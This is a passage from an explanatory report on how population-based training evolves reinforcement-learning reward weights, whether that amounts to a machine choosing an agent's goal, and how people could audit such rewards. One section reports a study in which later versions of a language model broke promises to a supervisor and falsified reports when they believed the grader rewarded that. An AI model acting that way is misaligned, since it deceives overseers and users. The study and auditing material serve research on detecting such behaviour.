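No public source appears to show a leading AI laboratory using PBT to set the reward weights of its language models. Xu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple wrote in November 2026 that PBT had been used little in this kind of training. The closest earlier work they name evolves separate populations of teachers and students, not reward weights. Laboratories keep many details of their training secret, so some may use such methods.

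### Agents that design rewards and launch training

AI agents can also take over the researcher's work of designing rewards. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes a coding agent that builds reward functions for real robots. For one task, it wrote a program to decide from camera images whether a robot has fastened a zip tie. People recorded a few minutes of successes and failures and specified how accurate and how fast the program had to be. The agent did the remaining work, and its program met the time limit of 150 milliseconds. The agent could study its mistakes on the test images but could not train on them or change how the score was calculated.

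Other agents also run the training. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, describes one that edits the training code for a four-legged robot, launches experiments and reads the logs to decide what to try next. People still direct each round of research. Similar agents train language models, and Xu and colleagues tried letting such an agent choose the mutations instead of PBT's random rule. In their preliminary tests, this approach was fragile and depended heavily on the prompt and the agent used.

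The table compares the main approaches. In each of them, people still supply the measure of success.

| Method | What it searches | Wait for feedback | Does the reward change during training? | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based training | Weights on a fixed list of events | One burn-in period | Yes, through copying and mutation | A table of weights, and their history if someone saved it |
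| Search across complete runs | Weights on a fixed list of components | A complete training run | No | A table of weights that worked from the start of training |
| Meta-gradients | The parameters of a reward network | One or more policy updates | Yes | The network's output in chosen situations |
| Code from a language model | Components, formulas and weights | Usually a complete training run | Only if the code includes a schedule | The program, and any notes that the model wrote |
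| Dynamic weighting for language models | The size of a combined reward | The next evaluation of the model | Yes | The rule for changing the reward, and a log of its values |
| Learned update rule (DiscoRL) | How experience changes the policy | A series of policy updates | The task's reward stays fixed, but the learned targets change | The task's reward and the network's outputs |

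## Whether an evolved weight is part of the agent's goal, and who chose it

When population-based training (PBT) evolves an agent's reward weights, nobody picks their final values. Whether a machine has therefore chosen part of the agent's goal depends largely on what "goal" means.

### Three things called "objective"

In Capture the Flag, the agent's "goal" can mean the outer objective of winning matches or the internal reward that the 13 event weights define. It can also mean whatever the finished policy pursues when it plays, if it pursues anything. Nobody wrote that third goal down, so researchers can only infer it from the agent's behaviour or the workings of its network.

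*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the source of much of the vocabulary for goals inside a policy. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective the system represents internally. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so. A neural network can likewise be good at a task without containing any goal.

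If training produces a network that itself searches for options that score well on an internal criterion, the network is a mesa-optimiser and the criterion is its mesa-objective. The training process is the base optimiser, and it has its own base objective. The behavioural objective is the goal that an ideal observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Even a bottle cap, which does no searching, has a behavioural objective, though it is not useful to know.

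An evolved reward is the base objective of reinforcement learning, not a mesa-objective, because it sits in the training code and not in the policy. Hubinger and colleagues call a system that tunes another optimiser a meta-optimiser, and PBT does this when it changes the reward weights.

| Objective in Capture the Flag | Nearest term in Hubinger and colleagues | Where it is | What set it |
|---|---|---|---|
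| Winning matches | The criterion of a meta-optimiser | PBT's rule for copying agents | The researchers |
| Internal reward | Base objective | A table of 13 weights | The researchers (events and signs) and PBT (sizes) |
| Whatever the policy pursues | Mesa-objective, or only a behavioural objective if the policy does no search | The network, if anywhere | The whole of training |

Jaderberg and colleagues, in the Capture the Flag paper, use "inner" differently from Hubinger and colleagues. In the Capture the Flag paper, the inner objective is the expected internal reward. Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between that reward and the goal inside the policy the inner alignment problem, and the gap between the reward and what the programmers intended the outer alignment problem. A badly evolved weight is therefore an outer alignment failure in Hubinger and colleagues' terms, even though it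 is part of the Capture the Flag paper's inner objective.

PBT is also an imperfect example of a meta-optimiser, because it copies whole policies along with their reward weights. Match results therefore select policies directly. An agent can play well because it copied a good network earlier, regardless of its current reward weights.

### The delegation argument

The claim that a machine chose part of the goal can be set out in steps:

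1. The internal reward shapes what the trained agent pursues.
2. An automated loop set the weights in that reward.
3. No person chose those values.
4. So a machine chose part of the agent's objective.

Step 2 doesn't support the conclusion by itself, though it seems to describe the method accurately. If a weight merely drifted at random, neither a person nor PBT chose its value. The conclusion can only hold for weights that selection moved, and the published Capture the Flag results don't show which ones those are.

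The internal reward affects behaviour. In the hungry-thirsty world, for example, an agent with a badly chosen reward stayed at the water and drank forever. But when training has pushed an agent towards an event, the agent may pursue the event itself, the reward for it, or something else that occurred alongside both.

### Is the reward what the agent is after?

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that trained agents will generally not make reward their main goal. The essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely in similar situations if reward followed it. The Capture the Flag agents were trained with such a method.

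Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each training update strengthens whatever in the network led to that action, perhaps a tendency to grab rubbish when it is in view. It would strengthen a tendency to seek reward only if that tendency had already helped produce the action. A robot that later learns what the button does has no particular reason to press it, because nothing in its training has made it act to get the button pressed.

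Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, then agents that reach the goal, agents that reach red objects and agents that seek reward all score the same, so selection on reward alone can't separate them.

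Turner also claims that a reward is a tool for building behaviour, not a statement of how good outcomes are, and gives reward shaping as the most prominent example. This fits Capture the Flag well. A weight of 0.5 on picking up the flag may mean only that updates of that size helped the network learn, not that anybody, including the agent, values a pick-up at half a point.

In some settings, the reward does determine the policy. For example, in a small grid-world where the learner repeatedly tries every action in every state, standard algorithms converge on a policy that is optimal for the reward, so the ratios between weights determine what the agent ends up doing. Turner replies that real agents never explore that thoroughly. The Capture the Flag agents certainly didn't, because there were too many possible views, with 540 actions to try in each.

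#### An agent that receives its reward as an input

Turner's argument relies on the network not seeking reward when training starts. The Capture the Flag agents began as random networks, so they had no representation of reward at first. But their training made it unusually easy to form one, because the network received the previous step's reward as an input and was trained to predict future rewards. It would be surprising if a finished agent had no representation of its internal reward.

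However, an agent can represent its reward without pursuing it. According to Jaderberg and colleagues, the agents had no direct access to the game events, so the reward input was the most direct information they got about those events. An agent that receives −2 when the opponents take its flag can use the number as a signal to run home without caring about the number itself, much as a person can leave a building when the fire alarm rings without caring about the alarm.

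Under Turner's definition, a reward optimiser reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward, which suggests a test. One could freeze the network of a finished Capture the Flag agent, then feed it a large positive number whenever it stood in a certain corner and zero for captures. If it started standing in the corner, that would be good evidence that it pursued the signal. If it kept capturing flags, it probably used the signal only as information. Jaderberg and colleagues don't report a test like this. It is reasonable to expect the second result, because the agents never faced a situation during training where chasing the number and playing the game required different actions.

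#### Language models that side with the grader

The best recent evidence against a general version of Turner's view comes from language models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. They tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training.

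Good behaviour alone can't reveal reward-seeking, because a grader usually rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only with a certain editing tool, and required them to promise a supervisor not to use it.

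| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. A similar gap appeared in the model's decisions about whether to falsify regulatory reports. Later versions also sided more with the grader against users and leadership on neutral questions of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, but their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. That difference rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that later versions had just become better at absorbing documents of any kind.

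Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on the internals of Claude Fable 5, which found that the model's unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. Suppressing its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. So in at least some modern systems, a representation of the reward process helps to drive behaviour.

This does not transfer directly to agents with evolved rewards. A language model has read about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so the tendency to seek reward, which Turner thought would be missing, can be there from the start. Turner's essay does not analyse the effect of such pretraining. Language models also train on many different tasks, and *Physics of RL* formalises why that could favour a general habit such as seeking reward, which helps on every task, over habits that each help with one. The Capture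 the Flag agents, by contrast, played one game, in which carrying the flag home was useful on every map.

The definition used in the o3 experiments also does not specify whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. If approval is only a means, the reward weights would be instructions the model follows to get something else it wants, rather than part of its goal.

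#### Two kinds of selection

PBT adds a selection pressure that ordinary reinforcement learning lacks. An agent that farmed flag pick-ups might collect a lot of internal reward but lose its matches, and PBT would overwrite it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a similar effect in language models. Developers test a model before releasing it, so a model that cares about being selected would do better than one that single-mindedly seeks reward, which can earn a high score and still not be released.

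Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also support similar motives. For a Capture the Flag agent, the equivalent would be wanting to be copied, which seems far beyond a network that sees only a small game screen. A simpler possibility is a patchwork of motives, each useful in some situations, which can score as well as any single goal. An agent that tends to take the flag when it is free, chase whoever has its own flag, and return to base when the alarm sounds would look just like one that wanted to win, if it had these habits in the right proportions.

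### When a proxy takes the place of the reward

Agents can also learn to pursue something that isn't in the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents mostly ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

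This is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and adds the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, so an agent that simply falls into a pit doesn't count.

Nothing was wrong with the reward in CoinRun, which was given only for getting coins. Even if PBT had evolved a weight of 7.3 on the coin, the trained agent might still not have pursued coins. Knowing an agent's reward weights exactly is therefore not enough to know what it pursues, whether a person or a machine set those weights.

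The case closest to an evolved shaping reward is a maze with keys and chests. Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Some spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed what they were carrying. The agents had come to pursue keys for their own sake, although keys were only a means of opening chests and carried no reward.

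If this can happen without a reward for keys, a direct reward for picking up flags should make it more likely. That gives some support to step 1, but only in a weaker form than the argument needs. A weight makes the agent more likely to come to pursue the event or something correlated with it, but doesn't determine which. There is also no reason to expect the strength of the pursuit to match the size of the weight.

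#### How a wrong goal survives training

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why training may leave such goals in place. Suppose that the proxy and the true goal call for different actions in a share $p$ of training situations, and that an agent pursuing the proxy scores zero there and perfectly everywhere else. If a perfect score is 1, its average is

$$(1-p)\times1+p\times0=1-p$$

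With $p=0.001$, the agent averages 0.999, so training to maximise the average score does little to correct it. The proposed remedy is to minimise the worst regret, the largest gap between the agent's score and the best achievable score in any situation. The proxy agent's worst regret is 1 however rare the situation in which it fails, so this training always penalises the failure.

PBT also selects agents on their average results. It would not detect a wrong goal that makes an agent lose one more match in a thousand, because after 1,000 evenly matched games luck alone moves a measured win rate by about 1.6 percentage points. More varied training helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, agents became much better at going for it.

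They also found that different parts of one agent can learn different proxies. The critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, while the policy simply went right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it and away from those positions in all 114 cases in which it got that far. Capture the Flag agents also have a policy and a value estimate, so inferring the goal of one from the other could be a mistake.

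### What people had already decided

Step 3 is true of the exact numbers in the final table. But Jaderberg and colleagues had already chosen the events, their signs, the starting range and what counted as success. PBT was left to find the means, which here was how large each reward should be for this learner to win matches. A defender of the method can say that this is no different from tuning the learning rate, which few people would describe as a machine choosing part of an agent's objective.

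Changing the learning rate affects how quickly and reliably an agent approaches the best policy for its reward, while changing the ratio of two reward weights can change which policy is best. The defence also works less well for the apple-collecting games, where evolution determined whether an agent gained or lost reward when other players did well. Whether to value another player's success seems more like a question about ends, although people still decided whose apples counted as fitness.

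The better reply to the defence is that an agent can keep pursuing a means after it has stopped serving its purpose. This can happen even in an ordinary match. Suppose a team is one capture ahead with 20 seconds left. To win, both players should guard their flag. But the reward table sets the same reward for a pick-up whatever the score or the time. An agent that has learned to value pick-ups would still run for the opponents' flag, while one that has learned to value winning would stay to guard its own, if it had kept track of the score and the time.

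The fetch test separates means from ends more sharply because it has no opponents, so guarding a base is pointless. Agents from the full game captured 37 flags per match. Jaderberg and colleagues also trained the same kind of agent on fetch alone, with a reward of 1 for each pick-up and capture, and it captured 44. The agents from the full game may have captured fewer partly because they spent time guarding. Specialised practice could equally explain the whole difference, and the paper does not report how long agents spent on guard.

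### Evolved drives

People often make the same point with biology. Evolution selects for leaving descendants, yet people care about food, love and many other things more than how many children they have. Hubinger and colleagues cite the decision not to have children as a possible case of human goals overriding what evolution selects for. Turner uses the comparison to show that selecting for something need not produce creatures that want it.

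PBT resembles human evolution more closely than ordinary reinforcement learning does, because it also has three levels. Winning matches corresponds to biological fitness, an evolved weight to an inborn liking for sweetness, and what the policy pursues to what a particular person comes to want. The liking for sweetness once led people to useful food, and it persists where sugar is cheap even though it is no longer useful there. A weight on tagging opponents could likewise outlast its usefulness if someone moved the agent to a game in which tagging didn't help.

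The comparison has limits, and Hubinger and colleagues themselves offer theirs as an illustration that wouldn't survive close scrutiny. It shows that selection can produce a creature with other goals, but not how often it will. There are also differences specific to PBT:

- A child inherits a liking for sweetness but not its parents' learned habits. A PBT agent inherits the entire trained network, so a learned goal can pass down a lineage after the weight that produced it has shrunk.
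- People go on learning from inborn rewards all their lives. A finished Capture the Flag agent has stopped learning, so its reward table no longer trains it.
- Evolution had no intentions for anyone to disappoint. The researchers did, and they could stop the run or change the measure of success whenever they liked.

*Two notions of a goal* adds that people are born with very few specific aims and learn most of them from feedback. If so, even in humans, evolution mostly supplies the feedback from which people learn their goals, rather than the goals themselves. An evolved reward weight is the same kind of feedback.

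### Hard cases

#### Is a discount factor a value or a setting?

Suppose an agent can make one capture in 10 seconds or prepare an attack that brings two captures in 20 seconds. At 15 steps a second, with a reward of 1 per capture, the options are worth

$$\gamma^{150}\quad\text{and}\quad 2\gamma^{300}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted reward is 0.22 for the single capture and 0.10 for waiting, so the agent should take the single capture. With 0.999, the values are 0.86 and 1.48, so it should wait. The discount factor therefore affects which policy is best, just as a reward weight does. By that test, it is part of the internal objective, while the learning rate is not.

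People fix a discount factor at 0.99 to make learning manageable, not because they think capturing a flag now is better than capturing it later. In the outer objective, a capture in the last minute counts as much as one in the first. Researchers set the discount factor by hand in Capture the Flag, while PBT evolved it in simulated football. If the discount factor is one of the agent's values, then people chose that value in Capture the Flag more or less by convention. The fact that a person set a number doesn't show that anyone considered what it would make the agent prefer.

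#### If the weight goes to zero and the behaviour stays

If a trained agent's weight on picking up flags is set to zero, the agent will almost certainly go on picking them up, because the weight affected its behavior by changing the network during training, and those changes remain. Hubinger and colleagues make the general point that, once training ends, what a system does no longer depends on the base objective. The one exception in a Capture the Flag agent occurs if the edited table of weights still supplies the network's reward input. The agent then loses a signal that it has just picked up the flag, and may play worse as a result.

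The weight seems never to have been the agent's goal, only a cause of it, but this doesn't show that the agent has no goal involving flags. Testing for such a goal would require seeing whether the agent adapts, for instance by finding another way round when its usual route is blocked. Langosco and colleagues formalise this by asking whether a goal or a fixed set of responses better explains an agent's path. In a small grid-world, a policy that kept heading for the goal's old position counted as goal-directed, while one that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else did not.

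If training continues with the weight on the pick-up reward at zero, agents may still pick up flags, because they can't capture a flag without picking it up. For the same reason, the fall in the pick-up reward during the original training doesn't mean that flags were less important to the agents by the end.

#### Different weights, identical play

Each time PBT mutates a reward weight, the copy starts with its parent's network. The two agents therefore play the same way at first, except for any effect of the reward input, which differs slightly after one kind of event. They share an outer objective and, as far as anyone could tell, pursue the same things, but their internal rewards differ, so further training would change them in different ways.

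It is harder to tell whether two agents have the same goal when they have trained for a long time on different reward weights and still play alike. If one set of weights is a multiple of the other, they differ only in scale. If the ratios differ, the agents may not have met a situation that separates them, like CoinRun agents before anyone moved the coin. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results later, depending on the motives behind it. But that difference has to be in the networks. Two agents whose networks would respond identically in every possible situation pursue the same thing, even if their reward weights differ.

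### Who answers for the result

If "objective" means the outer objective, people chose all of it, and PBT evolved the weights as a means of reaching it. The researchers are then responsible for an evolved weight, as they are for any other part of a design that they let software optimise. If the agents become reckless because recklessness helps them win, the researchers' mistake was to measure only wins.

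If the agent's goal means its internal reward, the delegation argument is partly right, because PBT set weights that help to define what the agent trains to maximise. But the designers are still responsible for those weights, since PBT can't consider whether a weight is acceptable, give reasons for it or be blamed. A lender that lets an algorithm set its interest rates is responsible for the rates in the same way. Delegation does change what the designers can reasonably be expected to have known. Nobody could have predicted that a particular weight would double, but the designers could have known that PBT could double it, and they could have checked the weight before using the agent.

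If the agent's goal means what the policy pursues, who set the weights matters much less. A person who had carefully picked all 13 numbers could still have produced an agent that runs past the coin. More of the responsibility then lies with those who choose the training situations and test the agent in unfamiliar ones. Anyone who puts the agent to a new use is also responsible, because a proxy that matched the intended goal in training can stop matching it when conditions change. Someone who resumes the agent's training takes on still more responsibility, because the evolved weights then shape the policy again, under conditions they were not selected for.

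## How people could audit evolved rewards

The evolved reward of a Capture the Flag agent is unusually easy to read, because it consists of 13 numbers and each belongs to an event with a plain name. A person could also read how the numbers came about. With 30 agents, at most 450 rounds of mutation, 13 weights per agent and a 5% chance of changing each weight, the expected number of weight changes in the whole run is at most

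$$30\times450\times13\times0.05=8{,}775$$

A log of that length fits in a spreadsheet. An auditor could find every change to the penalty for conceding a capture and check whether other agents later copied the agents that received those changes.

Most other automatically chosen rewards are harder to follow than a table of event weights. The reward network that Zheng, Oh and Singh trained for a two-legged body has about 5,800 unnamed parameters, which training adjusts repeatedly. When a language model writes the reward as code, people can read it line by line, but a long program, unlike a table of weights, may contain a condition that matters only in a rare situation.

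### Records to keep

An audit needs several records, and researchers have to decide to keep them before training starts:

- the parent of every copy, which gives each agent's lineage
- every reward weight, discount factor and learning setting before and after each update
- the fitness of both agents at each copy, with the number of matches behind it
- the starting values, random seeds, mutation rule, copy threshold and burn-in
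- saved networks from different points in training

If the training run records fitness, an auditor can compare each copy with its parent. In the family trees that Jaderberg and colleagues drew in 2017, almost every copy improved on its parent in image generation, but on Atari some mutations came just before a sharp drop in score, even late in training.

Software that keeps most of the records an audit would need has existed for years. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) describes a service that splits training into short sessions and records each session's settings, its parent and the saved network it started from. An auditor could use these records to trace a finished agent back to its random starting point.

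Saved networks take up far more space than the log. The service can delete the ones it has already evaluated, but then nobody can restart training from them. As a compromise, it could delete only networks with no descendants left in the population. If the final agents share 94% of their history, as random copying would produce, the service would keep at most about 1,300 of a possible 13,500 networks.

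Random seeds are of limited use for reproducing a training run. In the Capture the Flag project, 1,920 game processes ran in parallel and sent results to the agents as they went along. In a rerun with the same seeds, the agents would receive those results in a different order, and training would soon diverge from the original run.

### When different weights reward the same behaviour

Raw weights can mislead an auditor, because two tables of weights can differ in every entry and still reward the same behaviour. Doubling every weight doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does potential-based shaping, in which later deductions cancel each bonus.

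Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, developed a distance between rewards that ignores such differences. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. To calculate it:

1. Remove any shaping by replacing the reward for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$ with an adjusted reward.
2. Take a sample of moves and calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards. Correlation ignores overall scale.
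3. Convert the correlation into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

The adjusted reward is

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters $S$, $A$ and $S'$ stand for states and actions drawn at random. If a designer raises the potential of $s'$, the reward for entering $s'$ goes up and the average reward for leaving it goes down, and the two changes cancel in this formula.

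This example of the calculation uses invented weights. A player has no flag, is carrying the opponents' flag, or has just captured it. Rewards are not discounted, and impossible moves, such as capturing a flag without carrying one, earn nothing.

| Event | Reward A | Reward B | A, adjusted | B, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the flag | 1 | 6 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Loses the flag when tagged | −1 | −6 | −2.67 | −5.33 |
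| Captures the flag | 5 | 6 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | −0.67 | −1.33 |

Under reward A, the average reward for a move is 1/3 from the empty-handed state, 4/3 from the carrying state, 1/3 from the captured state and 2/3 overall. The adjusted reward for a pick-up is therefore $1+\tfrac43-\tfrac13-\tfrac23=1.33$.

In the raw tables, a capture is worth five pick-ups under A and one under B. After the adjustment, every number for B is twice the number for A, so the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. Adding up whole flag runs confirms this. A run that ends in a capture earns 6 under A and 12 under B, and a run that ends with the carrier tagged earns 0 under both. As long as no match ends in the middle of a run, the same behaviour earns the most under both rewards.

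#### A small distance can still matter

A and B are no longer equivalent with the discount factor of 0.99 that the Capture the Flag agents used. If a flag run takes ten seconds, a failed run is worth 37% as much as a successful one under A and 64% as much under B, so B gives an agent more reason to attempt runs that will probably fail. Yet the EPIC distance between A and B is only about 0.003.

The distance is small because it compares single moves, and a small difference per move builds up over 150 of them. Gleave and colleagues' guarantee allows for this. It limits how much return, measured by reward A, an agent can lose by following the best policy for B:

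$$G_A(\pi_A^*)-G_A(\pi_B^*)\le\frac{16K\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

The norm $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the rewards. $K$ grows when the sample of moves leaves out moves that the agents often make. At $\gamma=0.99$, dividing by $1-\gamma$ multiplies the limit by 100, so even a distance of 0.003 gives only a weak guarantee.

The choice of moves used to compare two rewards can also hide a difference between them. Gleave and colleagues designed a maze reward called Mirage that matches the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. On moves from an agent acting at random, Mirage was only 0.017 from the true reward, closer than a learned reward that trained good agents. Yet agents trained on Mirage did very badly. When the sample mixed random moves with an expert's, the distance rose to 0.40.

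*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that EPIC also ignores a constant added to every reward. Ignoring it is harmless if all matches last the same number of steps. But a simulated football match ends at the first goal, so a bonus of 0.1 for every step would give players a reason to avoid scoring.

#### What STARC changed

EPIC pairs states at random, so it counts moves that can't happen, such as a jump from one base to the other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that learned rewards may give inaccurate values for such moves. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, instead average over the next states that the environment really produces. One version of their adjustment is

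$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V(s)+\gamma V(S')\big]$$

where $V$ is the expected return of some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The averaging also removes differences that come down to luck. If half of all tag attempts succeed, a reward of 2 for each success has the same average as a reward of 1 for each attempt.

The method then divides each adjusted reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results. This distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove that the distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst possible loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, while EPIC guarantees neither bound. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random worlds, the STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

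In larger tasks, researchers have to estimate the distance between rewards from samples, which adds noise. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.9, though the true distance was 0. The estimated distance between the true reward and its exact opposite was 1.7, and the rewards in between ranked as expected. These estimates are therefore better for ranking rewards than for telling whether two are equivalent.

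Skalse and colleagues leave games with several learners to future work. An auditor of Capture the Flag could treat the other players as a fixed part of the environment, but would have to repeat the comparison whenever the population changed.

EPIC takes between seconds and a couple of hours on small tasks, so it may be most useful for comparing the final tables of reward weights from several independent runs. Gleave and colleagues suggest using it to group similar rewards, because a reward is more likely to be right if it belongs to a large group that different methods produced.

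### Retraining with altered weights

Retraining is the only way to tell whether a change in the reward mattered, because the distance between two rewards measures only the size of the change. The table gives the compute required, relative to one full Capture the Flag run.

| Test | What it would show | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze one weight halfway through | Whether later behaviour depends on the later change in that weight | Half a run |
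| Set one weight to zero halfway through | Whether agents still need that reward in order to improve | Half a run |
| Swap the reward tables of two agents | Whether better results come from the table or the policy | About 0.3% of a run |
| Train new agents on the final weights | Whether the weights work as a fixed reward | One run |
| Replay one lineage's recorded weights | Whether the schedule works without further selection | About 3% of a run, with saved opponents |
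| Repeat the experiment with new seeds | Whether a weight moves the same way each time | One run per seed |

The swap test takes little compute and checks for hitchhiking, where reward weights spread because the agent carrying them is strong for other reasons. Suppose a strong agent and a weak one each train for another 10,000 games, once with their own reward weights and once with the other's. If the strong agent wins 60% of its matches with its own weights and 59% with the weak agent's, its success owes little to its current weights, though they may have helped earlier in training.

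Setting a weight to zero has a practical advantage in Capture the Flag, because ±20% mutations leave it at zero. When researchers freeze a weight, PBT can compensate by changing the others, so a weight that seems unimportant when frozen may just be one that other weights can replace. Both tests need several repeats, since two runs from the same saved networks will differ by chance.

Training new agents on the final weights is the easiest test to misread. A poor result doesn't mean that the weights were useless during the original run, because weights that suit the end of training may not suit the start, as with PBT's learning settings in 2017. Gleave and colleagues found something similar for rewards learned alongside a policy by a method called AIRL. In their maze, policies that trained together with the changing reward scored about −5, as good as training on the true reward. New policies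 trained on the finished rewards scored −27 and −31.

Replaying the schedule avoids that problem. Li and colleagues' service can extract the chain of parents and settings behind one finished network and repeat its training. They built this replay function for retraining a model on slightly different data, but an auditor could hold one weight constant and replay the rest. In a team game, the auditor would also need opponents for the replay, which is another reason to save networks.

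Repeating the training with new random seeds takes the most computation of these tests, and it is the hardest to replace because agents in one population share too much ancestry to count as independent results. The robot-hand task takes 16 hours in NVIDIA's Isaac Lab, so ten runs in a row on the same computers would take just under a week.

### Testing the trained agent

Some tests don't require retraining the agents. In simulated football, the network that estimates future returns gave a separate estimate for each of the four reward components, and Liu and colleagues showed these estimates as bars beside match videos. Early in a match, most of the expected return came from running to the ball and moving it towards the opponents' goal. Once one team had a clear advantage, scoring and conceding made up most of it.

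Separate estimates of each expected reward are more informative than the weights alone, because each estimate combines a weight, its discount factor and how often the agent expects the reward. A large weight on an event that never happens contributes nothing. The estimates require little extra computation, but researchers have to build them in before training. They also describe predicted reward, which is not necessarily what the agent pursues.

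Liu and colleagues tested the policy more directly by changing what a player observed. At each step they replaced one piece of information, such as the ball's position, with ten plausible alternatives and measured how much the probabilities of the player's actions changed. The ball's position had the largest effect. A teammate's position had more effect than either opponent's, and this effect grew after 5 billion training steps, around the time players stopped crowding the ball.

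The test doesn't work for a policy with memory, because the altered information would clash with what the network has stored. The Capture the Flag agents had memory, so Jaderberg and colleagues tested for 200 facts using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from the network's internal state. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91%, where guessing scores 50%. The same probe scored 70% on an agent trained against copies of itself with Quake points as its reward. An auditor could add probes for the score and the time left, which an agent would need to know to protect a late lead.

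Researchers can also plot behaviour on the same time axis as the weights. Jaderberg and colleagues measured their 32 clusters of behaviour in 1,000 matches against mid-level scripted bots, so the test opponents stayed the same throughout. If home-base defence became common before the penalty for conceding grew, the larger penalty can't have started it. If the penalty grew first, that would be weaker evidence that it led to the defence, because the agents were also training against better attackers.

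Trials may be most revealing in situations that the fitness measure never scored separately. An auditor could start matches with one team a capture ahead and 20 seconds left, then count how often that team's players abandon their own flag. With 1,000 starts, the result would usually be accurate to within about three percentage points. Such trials are easy to run in a simulator, but someone has to identify the situations to test.

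### Limits on the search

Before training begins, researchers can limit how PBT may change the reward. Upper and lower bounds keep each weight within a range that a person has considered, but the agents will do worse if the best value lies outside it. A weight that stays at its bound is worth checking. Even without bounds, ±20% mutation cannot change a weight's sign, so it cannot correct a sign that the researchers got wrong.

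Li and colleagues' service lets users switch off mutation for chosen settings, which researchers could use to fix a safety penalty. To keep the other weights from growing relative to the penalty, they could rescale those weights after each mutation so that their absolute values always add up to 10. A penalty of 1 would then stay at a tenth of that total. They would also need to fix the discount factors. Fixing the penalty this way would stop PBT from weakening it if it turned out to be too strong, and rescaling would make the log harder to read because every mutation would change all the other weights.

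#### A measure that selection never uses

A second measure of success can be part of the fitness or separate from it. Li and colleagues allow several measures in the fitness, and can optionally count one agent as better than another only if it leads on all of them. If two measures are unrelated, a given agent beats another on both only a quarter of the time, so copying slows down. Including the second measure in the fitness also leads PBT to optimise it, which makes it less useful as an independent check.

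A measure that isn't used for selection can reveal harm, though it can't prevent it. In the 2017 image-generation experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues selected networks using one version of an image-quality score and kept another for reporting. PBT raised the score used for selection from 6.39 to 6.80 and the other from 6.45 to 6.89. The gains were about the same size, so there was no sign that the networks had improved only on the score used to select them. However, the two scores were closely related. A better check for a robot would be a measure quite different from its success rate, such as how hard it presses on objects.

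#### Human approval

A person who spent one minute on each of 8,775 weight changes would need 146 hours, nearly four working weeks. Requiring approval only when a weight has doubled or halved since the last approval would cut this to several hundred decisions, because a weight that randomly rises or falls by 20% at each change usually takes a dozen or more changes to double or halve. Training would have to pause for each decision or continue with the old weight.

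Requiring human approval works best for catching changes that are plainly unacceptable, such as a safety penalty falling to a tenth of its size. It helps less with small changes, because nobody can tell from the number alone whether a pick-up should be worth 0.4 or 0.5.

#### Reward Reports

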